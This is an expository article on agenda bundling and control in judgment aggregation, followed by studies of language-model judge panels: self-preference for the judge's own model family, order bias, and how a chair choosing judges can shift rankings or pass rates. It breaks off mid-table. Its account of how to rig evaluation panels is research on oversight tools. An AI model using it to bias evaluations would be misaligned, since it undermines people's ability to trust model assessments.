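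Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. Drutman recounts in *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies* that Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt devised it in 1976 and named it after Moise Ostrogorski, who had written at length about the harm of mixing issues in a single contest. In their example, which has two parties and three issues, 40 percent of voters agree with the Red Party on everything, while three other groups each agree with the Black Party on a different pair of issues. If those three groups are equally large, 60 percent of voters side with Red on each issue, but 60 percent vote for Black.

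### How much support a bundle needs

*Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation* (Alon, Falik and colleagues, 2013) studies a chair who may divide the whole agenda into bundles as she likes. The questions are unconnected, and the judges vote sincerely and consider all questions equally important. A judge approves a bundle if she supports at least half of its questions, and the panel passes a bundle if at least half of the judges approve it. The chair wants a yes on every question. This covers every other goal, because the chair can reword any question on which she wants a no. A *perfect bundling* is a partition of the agenda in which every bundle passes.

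A perfect bundling is impossible if fewer than a quarter of all the individual answers are yes. If *n* judges vote on a bundle of *c* questions, at least *n*/2 of them must approve it, and each of those judges must say yes to at least *c*/2 of its questions. Every bundle therefore needs at least *nc*/4 yes answers out of *nc*.

The bound of one quarter can be met exactly. Suppose one of four judges says yes only to question 1, another says yes only to question 2, and the other two reject both. Each question gets one yes vote out of four. If the chair merges the questions, two of the four judges support half of the bundle, and it passes on a tie with only two yes answers out of eight. But a quarter is not always enough. If one judge in four says yes to everything and the others say no to everything, no bundle can pass.

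### Finding the right bundle

A chair can get unpopular questions approved by bundling them with popular ones. *How to Put Through Your Agenda in Collective Binary Decisions* (Alon, Bredereck and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with four judges. Its rule is slightly stricter, since a bundle passes only if more than half of the judges each support more than half of its questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
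|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Judge 2 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Judge 4 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Suppose the chair wants questions 4 and 5 to pass. Each has only two supporters, and nobody supports both, so a bundle of the two would get no votes. If she adds question 1, the first three judges each support two of the three questions, and the bundle passes. If she then adds question 2, which is just as popular, the bundle fails because judges 3 and 4 now support only two of the four questions. If she also adds question 3, all four judges support the bundle.

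The chair therefore can't rely on starting with a small bundle and improving it. The same paper proves that deciding whether any bundle can pass is NP-complete. If every judge supports more than half of the agenda, the chair can merge everything and win unanimously, but the problem becomes NP-complete if judges may fall even one question short of that. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in either the number of judges or the number of questions, so a small panel or a short agenda offers little protection.

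Finding a perfect bundling is also NP-complete. The proof by Alon and colleagues starts from the problem of deciding whether items can be sorted into three classes so that every triple in a given list has one item in each class.

1. Each item becomes a question. For each triple, two judges support all three of its questions, and three more judges support one question each.
2. The agenda also contains filler questions that all these judges support, and the panel has some extra judges who reject everything. The numbers force any perfect bundling to have exactly three bundles. A judge then approves a bundle only if it contains an item she supports.
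3. With *T* triples there are 6*T* − 1 judges, so each bundle needs 3*T* approvals, which makes 9*T* in all.
4. The five judges for a triple can supply at most nine approvals: one from each judge who supports a single item, and three from each of the other two. There are none to spare, so those two judges must find one of their items in every bundle. The three bundles then solve the puzzle.

### The threshold at one half

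To see how often a chair could succeed, Alon and colleagues assumed that each judge agrees with her on each question independently with probability *p*. They found that her chance of success changes sharply at *p* = 1/2.

When *p* is above 1/2, she can merge the whole agenda into one bundle. With *p* = 0.6 and 101 questions, each judge supports most of the bundle with a probability of about 98 percent. Merging helps her mainly when the panel is small. Five such judges would pass a single question only 68 percent of the time, but they are almost certain to pass the bundle. A large panel would pass nearly every question separately anyway.

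When each judge agrees with her with probability below 1/2, merging questions lowers her chances. A judge who agrees with her 40 percent of the time will agree on at least two of three questions with probability 0.35, and on at least 51 of 101 with probability about 0.02. Alon and colleagues state that her chance of winning even one question goes to zero as the panel grows, provided that the number of judges is much larger than the logarithm of the number of questions. With very few judges and many questions, she will win some by luck.

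This part of the result holds only if a judge who is evenly split on a bundle rejects it, but in the model as stated, she approves it. The chair can exploit this by merging questions in pairs. With *p* = 0.4, a judge supports at least one question of a pair with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so a large panel would almost certainly pass every pair. The chair would win every question, or all but one if their number is odd. When ties count as approval, the threshold is therefore 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, rather than 1/2.

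At exactly 1/2, a single bundle of everything passes only about half the time. Alon and colleagues found a construction that almost always succeeds when there are enough questions, and it does not depend on ties:

1. The chair picks out the questions that fall just short of a majority, by between half a standard deviation and one. With 100 judges, these have 45 to 47 yes votes. They make up about 15 percent of the agenda.
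2. She groups them in threes. In a few of these triples the yes votes happen to overlap as in the Ostrogorski table, so more than half of the judges support at least two of the three questions. These triples pass.
3. She puts everything else into one large bundle, including the triples that failed. Since some unpopular questions are gone, slightly more than half of the remaining answers are yes. Each judge is now a little more likely to approve the bundle than to reject it, and with enough questions, a majority almost certainly approves.

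A computer can carry out these steps quickly, so a problem that is NP-complete in the worst case is usually easy when opinions are random. At *p* = 1/2, yes and no are equally likely, so the chair can obtain any combination of answers this way. But the proof relies on only about one triple in 200 succeeding, so its guarantee is useful mainly for agendas with thousands of questions.

### Accidental bundles and hostile ones

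Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, studied shorter agendas and whether bundling is harmful when nobody is trying to exploit it. In their model, a voter gains one point for each decision she agrees with and loses one for each she opposes. The group's score is the average over all voters and issues.

If every opinion is a coin flip, a single vote on a bundle of all *m* issues gives *n* voters an expected score of about 2/(π√(*nm*)). The score is positive because a bundle that contains more of what people like is more likely to pass. With 101 voters and 101 issues, it is only 0.006, compared with about 0.08 for separate votes. Randomly dividing the bundle into *k* parts multiplies the score by about √*k*. When voters mostly agree, bundling barely lowers the score, because each issue would have had the same result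 in a separate vote.

Bundling issues to save time usually does a group no harm, but the size of the majority for or against a bundle is a poor guide to how much support each issue in it has. Jones and colleagues constructed a case with seven voters and nine issues, in which seven issues have four supporters each and two have none. Each voter supports only four of the nine issues, so all seven voters reject the bundle, even though seven of its issues have majority support.

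Dividing a bundle can also lead a group to accept something most of its members oppose. In another of their examples, three vegetarians, three meat-eaters and one person who eats everything are ordering a pizza. The vegetarians and meat-eaters each dislike slightly more than half of the toppings, so the group rejects a pizza with everything by six votes to one. If the restaurant asks about the meat and the vegetables separately, both pass by four votes to three. When Jones and colleagues randomly divided random bundles in two, the whole outcome was reversed in about 3 to 9 percent of cases.

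A hostile chair does far better than chance because she can search for the partition that is worst for the majority. For agendas of 13 issues with opinions set by coin flips, nearly every group had a partition that defeated the majority on more than two thirds of the issues. In the most extreme case, the majority lost on 12 of the 13. Jones and colleagues allowed only bundles with an odd number of issues, so ties could not help the chair.

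### Real opinions and unequal weights

Real opinions are not independent, because people who agree on one political issue tend to agree on others. This might leave the chair with fewer useful disagreements. To test this, Jones and colleagues took answers on 11 issues from a 2020 survey of American voters and formed 1,000 imaginary committees, each with 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others. There are 678,570 ways to partition 11 issues, few enough for a computer to check them all.

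Every committee could be partitioned so that its majority lost on most issues, typically seven or eight of the 11. In the worst case, the majority won only on free trade agreements. Political alignment therefore doesn't prevent this kind of control. However, the researchers had dropped the four issues with the most consensus, as well as every respondent who was neutral on any of the remaining 11. This left 844 of 8,280 respondents, and a committee with more neutral members and more agreement might be harder to manipulate.

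The assumption that all issues matter equally is more doubtful. *All or Nothing* (2026), a survey experiment on real American ballot measures with several provisions, found that provisions voters dislike weigh more heavily than provisions they like. This negativity bias was strongest on the most complex and least polarized issue. In the Ostrogorski table, each of the three judges who approve the bundle dislikes one question in it. If that dislike counts more than twice as much as each question they support, they all vote no. The bias therefore makes it harder for a chair to pass unpopular proposals by bundling them, but easier to defeat popular ones that way.

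Strong feelings about a single issue can help her in other ways. Jones and Christakis (2025), in *Why Trump’s ‘One Big Beautiful Bill’ Is Bad for Democracy*, argue that someone who cares deeply about tax cuts might accept unwelcome immigration and energy policies in the same bill. This is plausible, but their simulations do not test it, because every issue in them has the same weight.

Both models also assume that the answer to one question doesn't affect what a judge wants on another. Someone who wants ham on a pizza only if it also has pineapple has no clear way to vote on ham alone, so merging the two questions may help that voter. Jones and colleagues also leave out vote trading, in which legislators give up something they care little about for something they care about a lot. Their conclusion that a high proportion of existing law would lack majority support if divided into its parts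 is therefore too strong. They show that a well-informed and hostile chair could produce such laws, but not how many real laws came about that way.

The chair must also be free to choose the bundles. Alon and colleagues leave open what happens if rules limit the number of bundles, their size, or which questions may go together. If the panel automatically divides every bundle into its parts before voting (*division of the question*), merging achieves nothing. Jones and colleagues similarly recommend that when a group has already collected everyone's opinion on every issue, it should use those opinions to decide each issue separately.

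### Swapping judges and questions

If we swap the rows and columns in the table of judges' answers, the questions become voters and the judges become issues. Bundling then becomes a form of lobbying, in which an outsider pays some voters to support everything she wants.

Choosing a bundle of *k* questions means leaving out the others, which in the turned table are the voters whom the lobby pays. The match requires changing the lobbying problem so that the lobby needs to win only half of the issues and each bribe raises the number of votes an issue needs by half a vote. If a lobby pays three voters out of nine, for example, an issue needs six votes instead of four and a half. The three bribed voters supply three of these, so the issue passes if at least three of the other six voters support it. The bribes therefore have the same effect as removing the three voters, and choosing which questions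 to bundle is as hard as choosing which judges to delete. Alon and colleagues use this correspondence to prove that finding a successful bundle of a given size is NP-complete.

Partitioning the agenda into several bundles corresponds to drawing electoral districts. Alon and colleagues imagine a referendum on a package of issues, in which each district adopts the whole package if its voters support at least half of the issues in it. The Ostrogorski table turned on its side has three voters and five issues:

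| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 | Voter's view of the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | no | no | yes | yes | no | against |
| Voter 2 | no | no | yes | no | yes | against |
| Voter 3 | no | no | no | yes | yes | against |
| District's majority | no | no | yes | yes | yes | for |

Each voter opposes three of the five issues, so no district would adopt the package if each voter were a separate district. If the voters form a single district, three issues have a majority and the package takes effect for every voter.

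Drawing districts to favor one side is called *gerrymandering*, and it relies on two techniques. *Packing* concentrates opponents in a few districts, where most of their votes are wasted, and *cracking* spreads them over many districts so that they narrowly lose each one. Jones and colleagues used both to construct the example in which voters unanimously reject a bundle of seven popular issues. Support is cracked in that example because each voter supports four issues, one too few to approve the bundle. Jones and Christakis call the bundling of unpopular policies "gerrymandering ideas instead of districts".

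### Dividing the judges into groups

Instead of merging questions, a chair can divide the judges into groups that each decide only some of the questions. Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues introduced this as *control by bundling judges* in *Computational Aspects of Manipulation and Control in Judgment Aggregation* (2013), with an example from the European Union. An EU law that must work the same way everywhere can let the European Commission or the Council adopt detailed rules, and committees of the member states supervise how they use this power. Some of these committees, such as the Customs Code Committee, cover so many topics that they split into subcommittees. Each subcommittee votes on its own issues, and the final act combines their decisions.

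In the formal problem, the premises are already divided into *k* parts, and the chair assigns every judge to one of *k* groups. Each group decides its own part by majority vote, with ties counting as no, and the combined answers logically determine the conclusions. The chair may have either the exact goal or the improvement goal.

The court convicts Don when all three judges vote on both the money (*a*) and the evidence (*e*). Zoe can divide the judges into two groups in six ways:

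| Decides *a* | Answer on *a* | Decides *e* | Answer on *e* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | no | Alyson and Cadi | no (tie) | not guilty |
| Alyson and Bill | no (tie) | Cadi | no | not guilty |
| Alyson | yes | Bill and Cadi | no (tie) | not guilty |
| Bill and Cadi | no (tie) | Alyson | yes | not guilty |
| Cadi | yes | Alyson and Bill | yes | guilty |
| Alyson and Cadi | yes | Bill | yes | guilty |

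If Bill alone decides *a*, the court adopts his opinion that the sum was trivial, and Don goes free. Alyson and Cadi decide *e*, but they disagree and a tie counts as no, so that premise fails too. This division reverses all three answers, although nobody has joined or left the court. If ties counted as yes, the court would accept the evidence, but Don would still go free because of Bill's answer on *a*.

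Dividing the judges into groups can be much more powerful than removing judges. Suppose 99 judges out of 100 consider the sum considerable. Zoe would have to remove 98 of them to produce a tie. If she can divide the panel, she only has to let the one dissenter decide *a* and assign everyone else to *e*. She can't reverse a unanimous answer this way, since every group would give the same answer. Reversing several premises at once is also harder, because every judge must be assigned to a group. If each group decides one premise, and the chair wants all of them to fail, at least half of all the judges must vote no on the premise their own group decides.

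Baumeister and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard under the premise-based procedure. They start from the problem of deleting at most *k* judges to get the answers the chair wants. They then add a new premise, which all the existing judges reject, and *k* + 1 new judges, who accept it but oppose the chair's wishes on every other premise. One group must decide the new premise and another must decide all the old ones. The chair also wants the new premise to pass, so she has to send the new judges to decide it, where they can outvote at most *k* of the original judges. Any original judge she sends with them no longer votes on the old premises, so she succeeds exactly when deleting at most *k* judges would have worked.

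The improvement goal is just as hard. Baumeister and colleagues add a conclusion that is true only if the panel gives every answer the chair wants, and they make this conclusion the only one she cares about. Any improvement then means she has got every answer she originally wanted. The same step works for adding, deleting and replacing judges.

There can be good reasons to divide a panel this way. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* (2005) describes a *distributed premise-based procedure*, in which each member specializes in one premise and votes only on that. Specialists may judge more accurately, but each premise gets fewer votes, so fewer people can correct a mistake. List calculates when the gain outweighs the loss, assuming that members make errors independently. In a group of 50 with two premises, where each member is right about a premise 60 percent of the time, specialization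 makes the group more accurate if it raises this figure above about 64 percent. With 52 members and four premises, the figure has to rise above 69 percent.

List also warns that the outcome becomes dependent on which specialists are chosen. In one example, three experts consider whether air pollution in a city exceeds a certain level and whether such a level would raise the risk of respiratory disease. Expert 1 accepts both premises, expert 2 accepts only the first and expert 3 only the second. Both premises pass by two votes to one, so the full panel concludes that residents are at increased risk. If expert 1 decides the first premise and expert 2 the second, the panel accepts that pollution is high but rejects the link to disease, so it no longer reaches that conclusion. If expert 2 decides the first and expert 3 the second, both premises pass and the panel concludes that residents are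 at increased risk. A chair who assigns the experts before she knows their opinions can't aim for either result, but the verdict still depends on whom she assigns.

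## How much does a language-model panel's verdict depend on which models sit on it?

Developers often have more answers to grade than people can read, so they use language models as judges. On a model panel, several models assess each answer separately, and a program combines their verdicts. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as three or more judges, with a majority vote on yes-or-no questions and an average for scores. Other panels compare two answers and vote on which is better. Whoever runs the evaluation chooses the judges, as Zoe does in Don's trial.

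Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed mixing models from different developers in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Most evaluators then used one large model as the judge, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, and Verga's team worried that it favored its own answers. They instead used a panel of three smaller models: Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. On three question-answering datasets, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did, at about an eighth of the cost, although Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on one of them. On another dataset, each model gave its own answers higher marks than any other judge did. Verga and colleagues left the choice of panel models to future work.

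Many evaluators still use judges from a single model family. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found 49 medical studies that used language models as judges. Of these, 36 used GPT models, including 27 that used no other family.

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, compared ten models' diagnoses of hospital patients in Johannesburg and needed more than 10,000 scores. They averaged the scores of three judges, each from a different company for diversity: Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 became available only at the end of the study, and the team kept the older judges for consistency with its earlier evaluations.

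The three judges were among the ten models evaluated, and nine of the ten came from a company that had made one of the judges. Bassett and colleagues nevertheless found no sign that judges favored their own diagnoses. All three judges ranked GPT-5.1 first, and Claude Opus 4.1, itself a judge, came last. But the judges were given the experts' diagnosis, which left less room for their own preferences than a question with no agreed answer would.

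### Separating favoritism from quality

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favor answers from other models in their own family when there is no answer key. The study used four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Models from each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. With six pairs of families, that makes 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own output.

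A win gives a family one point of support and a tie half a point. If a judge picks different winners when the order changes, the comparison counts as a tie. The table shows average support in percent. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Family | From its own judge | Its judge's average for the other families | Difference | The other judges' average for this family | Difference |
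|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 48.6 | +5.6 | 50.9 | +3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 46.0 | +16.0 | 54.4 | +7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 48.6 | +5.7 | 45.9 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 50.1 | −0.4 | 42.1 | +7.6 |

The first column of differences shows how much more each judge supports its own family than the others. This can mislead as a measure of bias because it ignores how much the other judges supported the same answers. The Qwen judge looks heavily biased, but Qwen's answers also did well with the other judges, so even an impartial Qwen judge would have supported them more than average. The Yi judge looks fair because Yi's answers did badly with every other judge, and its extra support only brought them up to average.

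Awuni and colleagues therefore hold the candidate fixed and compare judges. Write the support that judge *j* gives family *c* as

*P*(*j*, *c*) = ½ + *b*(*c*) + *γ*(*j*, *c*),

where *b*(*c*) is the family's general strength and *γ*(*j*, *c*) is the extra support from this particular judge. The strengths add up to zero over the four families, and so do the extras in each row and column. The other three terms therefore always average minus one third of the remaining one. Comparing families within one judge's row gives 4/3 × (*b* + *γ*), which mixes strength with favoritism. Comparing judges on one family cancels *b* and leaves 4/3 × *γ*.

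The uncorrected differences correlate at 0.95 with the families' strength. After the correction, every family gains between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points from its own judge, with an average of 6.7 (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). A rerun with smaller judges at full numerical precision gave an average of 6.6. Without the Qwen judge, the average drops to 3.7 points.

A judge could still be right to prefer answers from its own model family if it detects merits that other judges miss. To test this, the researchers had three people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They excluded one labeler under criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. Among the pairs that could be matched to the judges' verdicts, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of support by about 45 percent, or 47 percent after adjusting for the human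 verdict. This counts against the idea that the favored answers were simply better, though the human verdicts are a rough measure of quality because the two labelers agreed on only two thirds of the pairs.

Judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because the text is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), and the researchers used these probabilities to measure how predictable each answer was to each judge. The typical token had a probability of about 50 percent in answers from the judge's own family and 25 percent in other answers. Controlling for predictability shrinks the family effect by 61 percent. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, because text may also be predictable when it is well written. An experiment would have to vary an answer's predictability while keeping its quality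 the same.

### Changing the members

Awuni and colleagues then compared other panels with a balanced panel of all four families:

| Panel | Comparisons with a different outcome |
|---|---|
| One judge shares a family with one candidate | 18.5% |
| One family removed from the balanced panel | 2.2–13.4% |
| Qwen only | 22.1% |
| Gemma only | 58.3% |

These figures do not measure favoritism alone. Any change of judges will alter some close results, even if no judge has a favorite.

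The figure for Gemma mostly reflects a different fault, sensitivity to the order of the answers. The Gemma judge changed its choice of winner in 78.8 percent of pairs when the two answers were swapped. Random error cannot easily explain so many reversals. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability *p*, independently each time, it reverses itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. A judge that ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability *q* reverses itself with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Gemma's rate fits a *q* of about 0.88. Qwen, the most stable of the four judges, still reversed itself in 42.1 percent of pairs.

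Judging each pair in both orders prevents this habit from helping either side, but it also hides some favoritism, because a pair counts as a tie whenever the judge picks different winners in the two orders. Among pairs where the judge chose the same winner both times, the family lift is 21.1 points. Those pairs are a selected group and come disproportionately from some judges, so this figure is not a better estimate of the true effect.

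All four families date from 2024, and the experiment included no closed models, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The prompts were open-ended and in English, so the results may not carry over to mathematics or code, where a judge can check whether an answer is right. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use their measurements to build a panel that favors one family.

### The value of a friendly judge

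When three judges vote independently on two equally good candidates, a neutral judge picks each candidate half the time. A judge from the first candidate's family picks that candidate 56.7 percent of the time, which is one half plus the average lift of 6.7 percentage points.

With one friendly judge and two neutral ones, the candidate needs at least one neutral vote if the friendly judge supports it, and both if the friendly judge doesn't. Its chance of winning is 0.567 × 0.75 + 0.433 × 0.25, or about 53.4 percent. With two friendly judges, the neutral judge decides only when they disagree, so the chance is exactly 56.7 percent. With three friendly judges, it is 3 × 0.567² − 2 × 0.567³, or about 60.0 percent.

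| Friendly judges out of three | Chance of winning the majority vote | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 53.4% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 60.0% | 56.7% |

The advantage a candidate gets from having a judge from its own model family is larger under majority voting than under averaging. If the other candidate also has a judge from its family and the third judge is neutral, the contest is even again.

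An advantage of 3.4 points is hard to notice in any one comparison, but it matters in a long evaluation. For two equal candidates, the standard error of the win rate is about 5 points over 100 prompts and 1.6 points over 1,000. The friendly judge adds 3.4 points in both cases, so using more prompts makes the favored candidate's false lead look more certain.

For scale, Awuni and colleagues compared the 6.7-point lift with the gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard based on a model judge's comparisons. The median gap was 1.09 points, and the lift exceeds eight of the nine gaps. They do not claim that the lift would reorder that leaderboard, which measures something different.

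The calculation also assumes that the judges vote independently, but Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that models often make the same mistakes on the same items. If the two neutral judges always voted alike, the friendly judge would never affect the result.

### Tests with current closed models

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five judges, all closed models commercially available in fall 2026. It used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each judge compared the same pairs of answers in both orders. Han and Kim then ranked the nine competing systems by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes.

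Nine systems form 36 pairs. The table shows how many of them each judge ordered differently from the human voters, calculated from the published rank correlations. The last three columns show, in percentage points, how much more support the judge gave each company's systems than the voters did.

| Judge | Pairs in a different order | Anthropic's systems | Google's systems | OpenAI's systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
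| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 6 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 6 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 15 | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 2 | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

The choice of judge can change a ranking slightly or substantially. Human voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges placed it fourth. A majority vote of all five judges ordered four pairs of models differently from the human voters. That was closer to the human ranking than three of the judges were individually, but further from it than the other two.

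Han and Kim report that Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favor their own company's systems relative to the others. Company affiliation looks like a weaker explanation when judges are compared on the same candidates. Luna, from OpenAI, favored Anthropic's systems more than any other judge did. Flash-Lite favored Google's systems by 15.5 points, but Haiku, from Anthropic, also favored them by 12.6. Because preferences can be similar across companies and opposite within one, a panel with one model from each company is not necessarily balanced.

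A second judge from another company does not reliably confirm a result either. Human votes showed a clear winner in 23 of the pairs of systems that the study compared directly. Haiku and Flash-Lite each found the right winner in 22 of them and missed the same one, so requiring them to agree would not have caught the error. Requiring either of them to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's mistakes but left 15 of the 23 pairs undecided. The shared conclusion was right in seven of the other eight.

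Luna may have done poorly partly because it ran with its reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little. The researchers also dropped a planned sixth judge for practical reasons after seeing some of the results. Each human vote records what one visitor liked, so a judge that disagrees with it may be applying a better standard. Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus, matched the voters more closely, but this doesn't make it the better judge of accuracy.

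Evidence suggests that models favor their own answers when judging, but the size of this bias is uncertain. Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, reports that model judges prefer their own responses 70 percent more often than humans do. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that many such measurements do not separate self-preference from other effects. Correcting one confound they describe could reduce the measurement error by 89.6 percent.

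Models from different developers may also be related, for instance when one is trained on text the other wrote. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favor "student" models related to them, such as those from the same family. A chair who wants a friendly judge could look for one that is related to the chair's preferred model but comes from a different company.

### When different panels give the same ranking

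Some benchmarks' results barely change when the judges change. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how 25 models respond to users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Clinicians wrote a list of criteria for each of 718 conversations, and three model judges voted on whether each reply met each criterion. To choose the judges, the researchers tried all 455 possible panels of three from a pool of 15 models and compared each panel's verdicts with those of three clinicians on a sample of 75 conversations. They were looking for agreement with clinicians, but a dishonest chair could use the same search to find a panel that picks a favored winner.

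The best panel, made up of Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.732 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. But the 308th-place panel scored 0.718, and the best panel's lead over the second-place panel was not statistically significant. The best panel fell to 14th place when the researchers left out one type of criterion, whether the reply says that the chatbot is no substitute for professional care.

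The researchers then regraded the whole benchmark with the 308th panel, which shared no judges with the first. No model moved more than two places, and the top five stayed in the same order. Llama 4 Maverick came last of the 25 models in the main results, even though it was one of the judges.

The new panel was stricter, and the median model's score fell from 71.4 to 66.6 percent. If a regulator or a buyer set a pass mark of 70 percent, the median model would pass with the original panel and fail with the new one. A chair who chooses the panel may therefore be able to change how many models pass, even if the choice doesn't change their order.

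*Magis-Bench* (2026), which grades models on legal tasks at the level of a magistrate, used four judges. Removing any one of them moved no model by more than two places. One judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored its own work 0.62 points higher than the other three judges did on average. *Magis-Bench* attributes this to general leniency, because Gemini gave the top score to 19 of the 23 models. Comparing judges' scores for the same candidate is therefore not enough to show self-preference when a judge can give high scores to every candidate. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges divide one point in each comparison, so they cannot be lenient to everyone.

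*AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark for novelty in model outputs, removed the judge that shared a provider with the model being ranked, to test whether that judge affected the model's rank. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash kept their ranks and Claude Opus 5.5 moved up, so none of the four had owed its place to a judge from its own provider.

These results are consistent with the larger changes found by Han and Kim, who mostly compared single judges. Removing one judge from a panel of four leaves three quarters of the votes in place. Contestants' scores in *DistressBench* also ranged widely, from 41 to 88 percent, so a small shift could reorder only those with similar scores. Both of its complete panels agreed well with clinicians. This tests only one reasonable alternative panel, so a chair who deliberately picked judges with unusual tastes might still get a very different ranking.

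### Panels that must be unanimous

Some panels decide whether to accept a single piece of work, and a wrong acceptance may do more harm than a wrong rejection. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) studied such panels using database queries written by language models. They gave 15 open models 82 tasks and ran each query on ten test databases to see whether it returned the right results. The six best models then judged one another's queries, 492 in all. The researchers tested all 63 possible panels of one to six judges, and a panel accepted a query only if every member called it correct.

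Under this rule, adding a judge can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. A chair who wants more rejections can therefore add any judge without risk of getting fewer, and one who wants more acceptances can remove any judge. The choice of judge affects only how many verdicts change and whether the affected queries are mostly good or bad.

Ullah and Serwadda scored each panel by taking the share of correct queries it accepts and subtracting the share of wrong queries it accepts. A perfect panel scores 1, and a panel that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0.

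- Single judges scored just under 0.4 at best. Some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60 percent of the wrong ones.
- The best panels of two or three did slightly better. They still accepted nearly all the correct queries and somewhat fewer of the wrong ones.
- Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries, whoever sat on them, but they also rejected more correct ones.

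The choice of models mattered at every panel size. Panels that included OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss:120b and gpt-oss:20b, were often among the best, while those with Gemma 3 or Code Llama tended to rank near the bottom. The best panel also depended on which model had written the queries. As a lone judge, gpt-oss:120b scored above 0.8 on Code Llama's queries but only about half that on all the queries together. Code Llama scored about 0 on its own queries, so it could not distinguish its good queries from its bad ones. The stronger models did well on panels that judged their own queries, so banning self-judging could make some panels worse.

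The study covers only one database design, and most of the six models wrote correct queries for almost all the tasks, so the rates for wrong queries come from fairly few cases. The researchers did not test majority voting on the same queries, so their results do not show whether unanimity is the better rule. They recommend that a team relying on one model to write its queries test possible panels on that model's work.

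## Do more models on a panel bring more independent votes?

The main argument for a larger panel is the *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a question has two possible answers and each judge independently has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority of an odd-sized panel is right more often than a single judge. The majority's accuracy approaches 100 percent as the panel grows. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). Five judges reach 84 percent and nine reach 90 percent.

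All of this depends on independence. If the judges always miss the same questions, nine of them are no better than one.

### Counting effective votes

Let *r* be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the standard formula for the *effective number of votes* from the variance of the panel's average vote:

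1. Count a right vote as 1 and a wrong vote as 0. If each judge is right with probability *p*, a single vote has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent votes has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.
2. Correlation adds a covariance of *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of judges. The variance of the average becomes *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.
3. A panel of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges would have the same variance, so this is the effective number of votes.

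Since *r* is at most 1, 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* is at least *nr*, so the effective number of votes, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), is at most 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.25, even a thousand judges are equivalent to fewer than four independent votes.

The formula describes the precision of the average vote. The accuracy of the majority also depends on how the errors are distributed. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which tests language models' calls on stocks, assumes that some items are harder than others and that judges err independently once the difficulty is fixed. If difficulty follows a beta distribution and judges are right 70 percent of the time on average, this model gives the following results:

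| Error correlation | Effective votes of 3 judges | Majority of 3 is right | Effective votes of 9 judges | Majority of 9 is right | Ceiling on effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
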